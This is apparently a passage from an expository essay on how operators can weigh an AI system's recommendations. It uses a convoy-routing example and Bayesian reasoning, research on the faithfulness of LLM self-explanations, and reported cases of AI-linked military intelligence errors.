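An operator might ask a language model for a counterfactual, a change to the facts that would reverse its recommendation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this with seven models, which had to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from a few facts. The researchers collected each model's answers for every possible combination of facts, so they knew where its answers changed. When they asked for any change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed a house with every feature at its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to reverse the prediction. For incomes, the average share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

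In the convoy example, the first kind of answer would be that the system would recommend the short road if the detour took 100 hours, which is true but useless. The second kind would be that it would recommend the short road if the detour took 11 hours, which is false because the detour remains better up to 15 hours.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own classifications. Each doubling of model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability, perhaps because their models had to locate a numerical threshold, which is harder than changing "terrible" to "great". Kalyvas and colleagues also found that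 asking a model to identify its key reasons first made its edits more like those a person would choose, but lowered the success rate.

In both studies, the researchers checked the proposed change by running the model on it. An operator can do the same, and she can also supply any information the model identifies as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among several candidates and name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. He then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. In the other two, the difference was not significant. An irrelevant sentence could also change the choice, so a single changed answer is weak evidence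 that the model's stated reason was the real one.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Woodward's test can be applied to the machine as well as to the bridge. If a stated reason matches what an output depends on, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging explanations by how many new cases they let a reader predict and how often those predictions are right.

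The largest recent study of this kind is favorable to the models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Some pairs had two differences because changing only one can miss how factors combine. Five other language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it.

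The researchers scored each model by the share of the possible improvement that its explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have closed 9 of the 30 missing points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, with accuracy rising by about 4 to 11 points. Scores were lower for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diabetes (43%).

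The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This made predictions slightly less accurate. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by about 2 to 3 points for the other families. So the explanations seem to contain some information that only the model could supply, but most of their value comes from what any good explanation of the case would contain.

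Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. An officer could run a similar test by swapping the names of two units in a request and changing nothing else.

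The kind of explanation may matter too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict three small models' answers to questions about short passages. Showing the predictor a model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while showing it an explanation written after the answer raised the share by only about 3 to 4 points. Much of the larger gain again came from general information, since one model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers.

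*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in tests that use language models as predictors. The predictor may work out its own answer to the question and hardly use the explanation. Comparing results with and without the explanation accounts for what the predictor can work out on its own. But a small gain could still mean either that the explanation contained little of value or that the predictor ignored it.

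People may gain less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. An explanation helped most when it included a rule that also applied to the new question. So an officer should find "the detour is better whenever the risk at the bridge exceeds 40%" more useful than "the bridge looks unsafe".

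### Checking the argument itself

A stated reason is also an argument about the roads, and an operator can check that argument whether or not the reason is faithful. Suppose a language model recommends the detour, citing the risk at the bridge and the two delays, but its output depended on an email in which the commander said he preferred the long road. The explanation is then false as an account of the model. Ferrer can still look at the image, call the driver and do the multiplication. If the evidence is accurate and the conclusion follows from it, the detour is the better choice, and she understands why.

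She should not count the model's agreement as additional evidence, because it would have recommended the detour even if the bridge had been standing. She also cannot use its stated reasons to predict what it will recommend tomorrow, when there may be no such email.

Some reasons are easy to refute. In a preliminary test, Rastogi found that about 32% of the specific defects that the models named did not exist, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. An operator can catch such errors by reading what the model received. Omissions are harder to notice. A model can write a persuasive case for either road, and its case for the detour may be entirely true yet omit that the long road floods. If the operator also asks for the best case for the short road, that argument may mention the flooding, though she then has to check it too.

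Lack and colleagues think that asking models to give users reasons should be "actively discouraged", because people take the text for a record of human-like thought and defer to it. They support this with an argument, not an experiment. Their objection is weakest when the reader checks the reasons as she would check a stranger's, and stronger when an operator lacks the time or knowledge to do so. Moss has ten minutes and four more convoys to route, and an explanation he can't check gives him no more reason to take the detour than the advice alone.

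## Finding the limits of the evidence

Ferrer now knows that the advice to detour depends on a radar image and a driver's report. She doesn't know when the radar passed over the bridge, whether the driver saw the river himself, or whether anyone has been up the long road today. The list of inputs shows her what the system counted, but to find out how much that evidence can support, she has to ask about each item and about what the list leaves out.

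| Question | Radar image | Driver's report |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | Which radar took it, and who matched it to this bridge? | Did he see the bridge, or did someone tell him about it? |
| How old is it? | When did the radar pass over? | When was he at the river? |
| What does it leave out? | What could have happened since, or be invisible to radar? | Which parts of the bridge could he not see? |
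| Does it depend on another item? | Had the person who read the image already heard from the driver? | Had the driver already seen the image? |
| Does it resemble the tested cases? | Did testers use bridges and weather like these? | Did testers use reports from drivers, or from trained scouts? |

Most of the answers are short, often just a name or a time, and the system could display many of them. When nobody can answer a question, she has found a limit of the evidence.

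### Where an item came from and how old it is

The driver speaks over a radio, a clerk types the name of the bridge, and software matches the name to a point on a map. Each step can add an error to the driver's report, so it helps to go back to the earliest source she can reach, which here is the driver. He can also tell her whether he saw that the bridge was out or concluded it because the trucks ahead of him had turned around. Trucks turn around for many reasons, so that conclusion is weaker evidence than seeing a gap.

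A record can have several dates. If a clerk reformatted the driver's report this morning, the file is new, but the evidence is as old as the driver's visit to the river. The age of evidence matters more when what it describes changes quickly. A ten-year-old measurement of the river's width is probably still good, while an hour-old position for a moving truck is nearly useless.

Bridges are somewhere between the two. In the earlier count, 90 bridges had both a bad image and a driver's report, and 54 of them were down. Suppose both items are two days old, and engineers make half of all fallen bridges passable within two days. Then only 27 of the 90 are still down, or 30%, and the convoy should take the short road. But if the river has been rising instead, and a third of the 36 standing bridges have since collapsed, 66 of the 90 are down, or 73%. Ferrer has to know what has been happening at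 the river to correct for the age of the evidence, because simply lowering the figure would be wrong if more bridges have collapsed.

### What nobody looked at

The screen shows no reported problems on the long road. Patrols may have driven it all day and found it clear, or nobody may have driven it. The lack of a report is evidence that the road is clear to the extent that someone would have reported a blockage.

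Suppose the long road has a 10% chance of being blocked, a patrol that meets a blockage reports it 90% of the time, and patrols never report a blockage on a clear road.

| Use of the long road today | Chance that a blockage would have led to a report | Chance that the road is blocked, given no report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has driven it | 0% | 10% |
| There is an even chance that a patrol has driven it | 45% | 5.8% |
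| A patrol has driven it | 90% | 1.1% |

If *d* is the chance that a blockage would have led to a report, the likelihood ratio of hearing nothing is 1 − *d*. With a patrol on the road, this ratio is 0.1, and the odds of a blockage fall from 1/9 to 1/90. With nobody on the road, it is 1 and the odds don't change, even though the screen looks the same.

Missing reports matter for the bridge too. Suppose headquarters forwards only reports of trouble, and two other drivers went past the bridge today and radioed nothing. By the rates used earlier, a driver who passes without reporting the bridge out has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the drivers' reports are independent, one such driver lowers the odds that the bridge is out from 1.5 to 0.75, a chance of 43%, and two lower them to 0.375, or 27%, which makes the short road the better choice. But if those two drivers took another route, their silence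 is not evidence about the bridge, and the chance stays at 60%. Ferrer therefore needs to know who went past the bridge as well as who reported it out.

The way someone asks a question can have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies, much like confirming evidence, make people more confident but no more accurate. An officer who asks a language model for signs that a bridge has fallen may get several real ones and never hear about the other evidence.

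Losing evidence for a claim is also different from gaining evidence against it. If an engineer has just walked across the bridge, that is evidence the bridge is standing. If the driver turns out to have been drunk, the chance that the bridge is down only goes back to 33%. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of information a *rebutting* defeater and the second an *undercutting* defeater. An officer who confuses the two may treat a discredited warning as evidence that the bridge is standing.

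### A crane on the deck

An engineer now tells Ferrer that a crane has been standing on the near end of the bridge since yesterday. Suppose a crane breaks up the outline of a deck on radar, so that an image like this one is equally likely whether or not the far span has fallen. The image then has a likelihood ratio of 1, which has the same effect as leaving it out, and the chance that the bridge is down falls to 25%.

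This assumes that the crane itself is not evidence of a collapse. But engineers may bring cranes mostly to damaged bridges. If a crane is twice as common at a fallen bridge as at a standing one, the crane doubles the odds that the bridge has fallen from 1/3 to 2/3, or a 40% chance.

The correction is also right only if the system had not already accounted for the crane. Suppose engineers log their cranes and the system reads the log. Its ratio of 4.5 for the image then already takes the crane into account, and may still be that high because the gap in the outline is at the far end, away from the crane. If Ferrer lowers the 60% to 25%, she counts the crane twice and sends the convoy to a bridge that is probably down.

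Imagine two systems that differ only in whether they read the log. Cranes on bridges are rare, so the two have almost the same record, and both are well calibrated. Tonight both put the chance at 60%. An officer who has just heard about the crane should keep to 60% if her system reads the log, but go down to 25% if it doesn't. She therefore needs to know more than a machine's accuracy to combine its answer with what she knows herself.

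She can enter the crane and run the calculation again. If the figure drops to about 25%, the first calculation left the crane out. If it stays at 60%, the system may already have counted the crane, or it may be unable to use the information. She could tell which by finding the crane among the inputs, deleting it and checking whether the figure changes.

### One source counted twice

Suppose there is no crane, but Ferrer calls the driver and learns that he never reached the river. A sergeant at a checkpoint showed him the radar image, and he wrote his report from that. The system has therefore counted the same evidence twice.

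Counting the bridges gives the right figure. Of the original 1,000, 270 had a bad image, and 90 of those were down while 180 were standing. A driver who copies the image will report the bridge out at all 270, so his report rules out none of them. The chance that the bridge is out is still 90 in 270, or 33%. In general, the likelihood ratio of a second item of evidence has to be calculated using only the cases that fit the first. This makes no difference when the two items are independent, but the ratio is 1 when one is a copy of the other.

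Partial copying falls in between. Perhaps the driver saw the image and then went to look for himself, half expecting to find a gap. Suppose such drivers report the bridge out at 80% of fallen bridges and 50% of standing ones. They would then report 72 fallen bridges and 90 standing ones as out, so a bridge reported out has a 44% chance of being down. The detour is still the right choice, but by a much smaller margin than at 60%.

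Errors of this kind grow quickly. If five units describe the image in their own words and the system treats their reports as coming from five drivers at the river, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times, raising them from 0.5 to 121.5. The system then puts the chance at 99%, when it should be 33%.

Two mistakes can also occur together. If a crane explains the image and the driver copied the image, neither item provides any evidence, and the chance returns to its original 10%. An officer who knew about the crane but hadn't called the driver would put the chance at 25%.

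Copying is hard to detect from agreement alone, since accurate reports also agree. Shared mistakes are better evidence. If two reports both call a river by a neighboring river's name, they probably have a common source. A language model that rewrites incoming reports in a uniform style may correct the name and remove odd phrases, along with other signs that one report came from another.

### Whether the tests covered a case like this

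Every bridge differs from the ones in the tests, but most differences don't matter. A difference matters if it changes how often the evidence appears when the bridge is down or when it is standing. A different coat of paint won't change a radar image, but scaffolding might. Suppose testers studied bare steel bridges and saw a broken outline for 90% of those that were down and 20% of those that were standing. Tonight's bridge is wrapped in scaffolding, which raises the rate for standing bridges to 60%. The ratio of the two rates falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and the chance that the bridge is down falls from 60% to 33%.

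The condition of the data matters as much as the type of bridge. If the testers used images less than an hour old, their results don't cover an image from last month, even of the same bridge on an equally dry day. An operator can check this without knowing how the software works, as long as the test report gives the age of the test images and the screen shows the age of tonight's image.

### The Chinese ship

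In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four sources told them that the military had planned to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources say armed troops were preparing to board, and two say planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

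Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent out the report.

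The analyst needed to recognize that the chatbot's statement about the cargo was an inference, and to find the line in the manifest or intercepted message on which it was based. If no line mentioned nuclear components, the analyst then needed to ask what else the listed goods could be. Many industrial parts have both civilian and military uses, so a manifest consistent with a weapons program may be equally consistent with a factory.

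The starting chance matters here too, because very few ships carry such things. Suppose, with invented figures, that one cargo in 10,000 is part of a weapons program, and that a chatbot flags 99% of those cargoes and 1% of the others. Out of a million cargoes, it flags 99 that are part of a weapons program and 9,999 that are not, so a flagged cargo has about a 1% chance of being part of one. The analyst may have had a good reason to look at this ship in particular, which would raise the starting chance. Anyone acting on the report would need to know that reason.

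The officers who received the report faced a different problem, because they saw a familiar document that appeared to draw on a manifest, open sources and intercepts. Three sources make a strong case when they independently point to the same cargo, but the chatbot had combined these, and one misreading of the manifest could have determined how it read everything else. The standard format was not evidence either, since the analyst could have used it for any conclusion. To judge the report, the officers had to know who or what had drawn the conclusion, and which of the sources would have supported it alone. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes CNN's finding that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the officers could not assume that anyone had checked either point.

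The story depends on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the manifest information responded to CNN. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not say where the ship was headed. One source called the report "entirely false", but without the chatbot's output, outsiders can't tell whether it misread an entry in the manifest or made one up.

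### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. It reports that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

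Suspicion soon fell on old data. Military Times cites CNN's report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. Shafirko (2026), *Bloomberg Learned of US Mistakes Before the Strike on a School in Iran*, from the Russian state outlet Vesti, summarizes a later, more specific Bloomberg story from June. According to this summary, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets some years before the war noticed changes at the site, which US files listed as military. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. A summary from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, *Bloomberg Learned the Reason for the US Strike on a Girls' School in Iran*, dates the analyst's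 note to 2019.

If this is right, the military had the decisive evidence for years. A planner who opened the target file would have found nothing against the military classification, because the correction was stored somewhere else. To judge the entry, the planner would have had to know when someone last looked at the site and whether corrections would appear in the file. The analyst needed to know that a note in that tool would not reach the people choosing targets. The coordinates could also be accurate while the entry was wrong, since they show where a building is, not who uses it.

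Public evidence could also have exposed the mistake. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone could have found online. But a planner needs a reason to search, and there were many targets. According to Military Times, which cites *The Washington Post*, the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and let the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that some intelligence in the target files was several years old, and that officials had reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

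Nobody can recheck a thousand sites in a day, but a planner who knows when each entry was last reviewed can decide where to start. Suppose, using invented figures, that 990 of 1,000 entries are correct. The 800 entries reviewed in the past year contain 2 errors, and the 200 that nobody has reviewed for five years contain 8. A planner with time for 200 checks would catch 8 of the 10 errors by checking the entries that have gone longest without review. A planner who knew only that the list was 99% accurate would have to choose at random, and would catch about 2.

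How far AI contributed is still in dispute. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that remains unpublished. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, the officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *A Failure of Intelligence and Technology* (Kalinin, 2026), a summary from the Ukrainian outlet Focus, identifies the AI system as Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) takes the opposing view, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign.

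These accounts may be compatible. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, and Maven could then have carried it into a strike plan faster than anyone checked it. Judging how much difference Maven made requires knowing what would have happened without it. Planners working by hand from the same database would have seen the same wrong entry, but they might have spent hours studying the site and noticed a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, so planning by hand might not have been careful either.

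*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars analysis of early military AI in Somalia, finds that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting, and finds no evidence that AI reduced harm. That counts against the claim that such systems have made strikes safer. But the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, and the finding is weak evidence about a single strike years later in another country.

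Other basic facts are missing. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack but could not establish how many munitions hit the school or compile a complete list of the dead. It blamed the Pentagon's lack of information and the Iranian government's politicization of the attack. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The Straits Times reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran and that Tehran committed crimes against humanity. A finding about legal responsibility would not by itself establish what part the software played.

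Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The value of the added checks depends on which sources they use. A program that consults the same database will find the same classification, and a planner who counts its agreement as confirmation makes the same mistake as the system that counted the copied driver's report. A program that examines new images and public websites could find a school that the database lacks, but the planner would still need to know how often it misses one. If it recognizes 80% of schools, it will return "no school found" for one school in five, the same message it returns for a barracks.

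## Working out what would change the decision

Before the trucks leave, a colleague asks Moss and Ferrer what would make them take the short road after all. Ferrer would change her mind if the driver had meant another crossing, if an engineer had walked across the bridge, or if the long road had flooded. Moss would change his if the system changed its recommendation, or if it had sent him on enough bad detours. He is deferring to the system. His answers are all about the system rather than the roads or the bridge, so he would have accepted the opposite advice just as readily.

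The same seems true of anyone who can't say what would reverse a recommendation, because judging requires being able to reach a different answer when the reasons change. But some people judge well without being able to give their reasons. Miller's (2023) *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* cites Gary Klein's research on experts, who tend to start from an intuition about which options are likely and only then check them. It also cites a study in which doctors diagnosing digestive diseases did significantly better by intuition than by reasoning from hypotheses.

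Suppose a veteran route planner glances at the radar image and says that the bridge is standing, but can't describe what she sees in it. She isn't deferring to anyone, because she would have answered differently if the image had shown a real collapse. So the claim should be about what a person would do if the reasons changed, not about what they can put into words. Being able to state what would reverse the decision is good evidence of judgment, but a person who can't may still have it. A headquarters can test the planner by showing her images of bridges whose condition it already knows, along with advice that is sometimes wrong. If her answers match the advice rather than the condition of the bridges, she is deferring without realizing it.

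Intuition also has to be learned. Miller cites evidence that many biases are less common when people can practice a task and see how their answers turn out. Convoy commanders who take the detour often never find out whether the bridge was down, so they may learn less about bridges in twenty years of routing than a doctor learns about ulcers in twenty years at a clinic. And even if the planner is excellent, the officer who relieves her at midnight can't tell which news would justify bringing the trucks back, and has to defer to her.

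### Rebutting and undercutting

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the bridge is standing, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the evidence that it is down. Suppose an engineer radios that the bridge is standing, and engineers say this ten times as often about standing bridges as about fallen ones. The odds that the bridge is down fall from 1.5 to 0.15, which is a 13% chance. If we instead learn that the driver meant another crossing, his report no longer counts and the chance returns to 33%. Either piece of news makes the short road the better choice, but new evidence could reverse that decision much more easily after the second. At 33%, one more report that the bridge is down would make the detour better again if its likelihood ratio were only 1.4, while at 13% the ratio would have to be about 4.5.

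*Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) examines Scott Sturgeon's argument that rebutting defeaters work alone, while undercutting defeaters work only together with beliefs about what one's belief is based on. This may or may not hold in general, but it fits Moss, who would see that news of a standing bridge counts against the advice but would not see that news of a lost driver also counts against it.

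A warning that the whole system fails in floods would be useful to him, but once he stops believing the system, he has no other evidence about tonight's bridge. Ferrer can discard the 60% and still weigh the radar image and the driver's report herself.

A defeater can also be misleading. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he was abroad and that his twin brother was at the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Once the witness learns this, the belief that Tom stole the book is as justified as it was before. An enemy who wanted the convoy on the short road could radio that the driver had been lost, so an officer should ask where a correction came from, just as she would with the original report.

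### Where the threshold comes from

The advice reverses if the chance that the bridge is down falls below a threshold, which depends on the costs. If *p* is that chance, the two roads are equally good when 25 × *p* = 10, so the threshold is 40%.

The threshold also follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary detour wastes 10 hours. Driving to a fallen bridge costs 25 hours, which is 15 more than the detour would have cost. The threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two:

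10 ÷ (10 + 15) = 0.4

This formula works for any choice between two actions that depends on one uncertain fact. It comes from medicine. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. They extended the method to diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

A recommendation can therefore change in two ways. New facts about the bridge move the chance, and new costs move the threshold.

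| What changes | Chance that the bridge is down | Threshold | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | Detour |
| The driver meant another crossing | 33% | 40% | Short road |
| Flooding lengthens the detour to 16 hours | 60% | 64% | Short road |
| The commander considers a wasted trip to the river as bad as a 40-hour delay | 60% | 25% | Detour |
| The commander takes that view, and the driver meant another crossing | 33% | 25% | Detour |

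In the last row, the correction about the driver no longer matters. An officer who knows that this correction reverses the advice but doesn't know why would send the trucks to the river against her commander's wishes.

Road data can supply the hours, but not how bad it is for a convoy to be stuck at a river within range of enemy guns. The commander has to decide that, or the operator has to work it out from the commander's orders. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that even in medicine, the original model did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding. Average delay is also the wrong measure for trucks carrying blood that will spoil in twelve hours. If the short road takes one hour when it is clear, the detour takes 11 and always delivers the blood in time, so the detour is better however small the risk that the bridge is down.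 If the short road takes three hours, the detour takes 13 and never delivers the blood in time, so the convoy should try the short road unless the bridge is certainly down. The system's calculation of average delay is the same in both cases.

Doctors' thresholds vary just as widely. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that inferred thresholds from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The threshold for treatment was about 80% for hospital patients in a stable condition and about 3% for unstable ones, who might die if the doctors waited.

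The same review found that doctors' intuitive thresholds don't match the ones calculated from harms and benefits. For a common form of tuberculosis, the calculations gave about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. An officer can look for a similar gap in her own decisions. If she accepts the figures of 10 and 25 hours but would never order a detour at less than 70%, she has either left out a harm that matters to her or made a mistake.

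### Looking before choosing a road

The routing system compared two roads, but Ferrer can also find out more before she picks one. Suppose the convoy can wait an hour for a drone to establish for certain whether the bridge is standing. She will then take the detour only if the bridge is down, so her average delay is 1 + 10 × *p* hours. At 60%, that is 7 hours, compared with 10 if she orders the detour at once.

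The drone saves time only when it changes her decision. Without it, she would order the detour. Four times in ten, the drone finds the bridge standing and saves her 10 hours, an average of 4 hours. Subtracting the hour of waiting leaves an average saving of 3 hours.

| Chance that the bridge is down | Short road | Detour | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 20% | 5 hours | 10 hours | 3 hours |
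| 40% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 60% | 15 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| 95% | 23.75 hours | 10 hours | 10.5 hours |

Looking first is better than the detour when 1 + 10 × *p* is less than 10, which means *p* is below 90%. It is better than the short road when 1 + 10 × *p* is less than 25 × *p*, which means *p* is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. It saves most at the 40% threshold, where the two roads are equally good on average and the officer has the least reason to prefer either.

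Few checks are certain. Suppose cloud obscures the drone's view, so that it reports a collapse at 90% of fallen bridges and 20% of standing ones, and its mistakes are independent of the other evidence. If the chance that the bridge is down is 60%, looking first now averages 8.7 hours, which is still better than the detour, but by much less than with a certain check. The check is worth an hour only if that chance is between about 19% and 74%. At 85%, even a report that the bridge is standing would leave a 41% chance that it is down. She would order the detour whatever the drone reported, so she should not wait for it.

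Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors the same rule. If the chance of disease is below a *testing threshold*, they should neither test nor treat, and if it is above a *test-treatment threshold*, they should treat without testing. A National Academies text gives the example of a patient whose chance of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76%, even an accurate test can't change the treatment. Officers who are unsure tend to ask for more information, and they can use this rule to work out whether any possible answer would send the trucks another way.

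### Stanislav Petrov

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop of an automated system are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of September 26, 1983, Petrov was in charge of a command center that received data from early-warning satellites when a computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more.

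The best account is in Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But they could see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the command center above his that the alarm was false.

Petrov later explained that he had thought a surprise attack unlikely, even at a tense time, and had expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened. The small number of missiles was a rebutting defeater and the system's immaturity an undercutting one. He told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that the strength of the alert had also made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure that this was possible in the circumstances.

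Some accounts add that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Petrov can't have learned much from this, because he decided less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the possible warning time at 15 minutes from radar and perhaps 30 from satellites. On those figures, the radars would not yet have detected even a real attack. But he had reason to expect confirmation in the satellite picture by then, and there was none.

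Luck played a large part. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over an American missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and that each new "launch" was another cloud. If there had been a few hundred bright clouds instead of five, Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, would have supported the alarm instead. That reason was also weaker than it sounds, since a satellite system unreliable enough to falsely report five missiles might also have missed several hundred. Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he was never sure.

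He also thought that his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would have raised the alarm. Podvig describes an incident that suggests otherwise. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake.

Petrov may not have saved the world. Podvig finds that the alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain of command automatically, contrary to the popular story that Petrov kept it from his superiors. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command that night, making it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig concludes that the danger has been somewhat exaggerated, though he has written that Petrov deserves praise for his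 decision. Petrov had no way of knowing how his superiors would react.

It is harder to say how much his decision depended on the evidence. According to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he insisted until the end of his life that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic, and recalled telling himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war. If he had decided never to confirm an attack, he would have given the same report even if the screen had shown a thousand missiles and a clear picture of their exhaust. His other reasons suggest that such a picture would have changed his mind. Nobody can now tell which is true, because he did not write down beforehand what would have convinced him.

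### Evidence for and against instead of advice

Most recommendations come with reasons in their favor, which don't help people work out what would reverse them. Miller compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces what they think is the right answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the reasons for and against it. Miller proposes that decision-support systems work like Prudence, and calls this *evaluative AI*.

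His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely conditions out of seven and lets the doctor examine each one. For a common skin cancer, it might list the lesion's location, color, scarring and bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of color as evidence against. A screen designed this way for the convoy would show the radar image and the driver's report on one side, and the facts that most bridges stand and no engineer has reported damage on the other. It would leave the choice of road to Ferrer.

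Miller draws on a study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller admits that his proposal takes more effort than a simple recommendation and that people may ignore the evidence as they have ignored explanations. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that allow time to think, so Moss's ten minutes would be too short. He also says it doesn't help establish what matters to the people affected, so the commander would still have to judge how bad each outcome would be.

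*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system when it showed them evidence for and against hypotheses than when it gave recommendations. But they were also slightly more likely to reject good advice.

A more recent experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), did not find the gain in accuracy. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. One group had no help. Others received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, either alone or with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, and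 those who received only a recommendation took 28.9.

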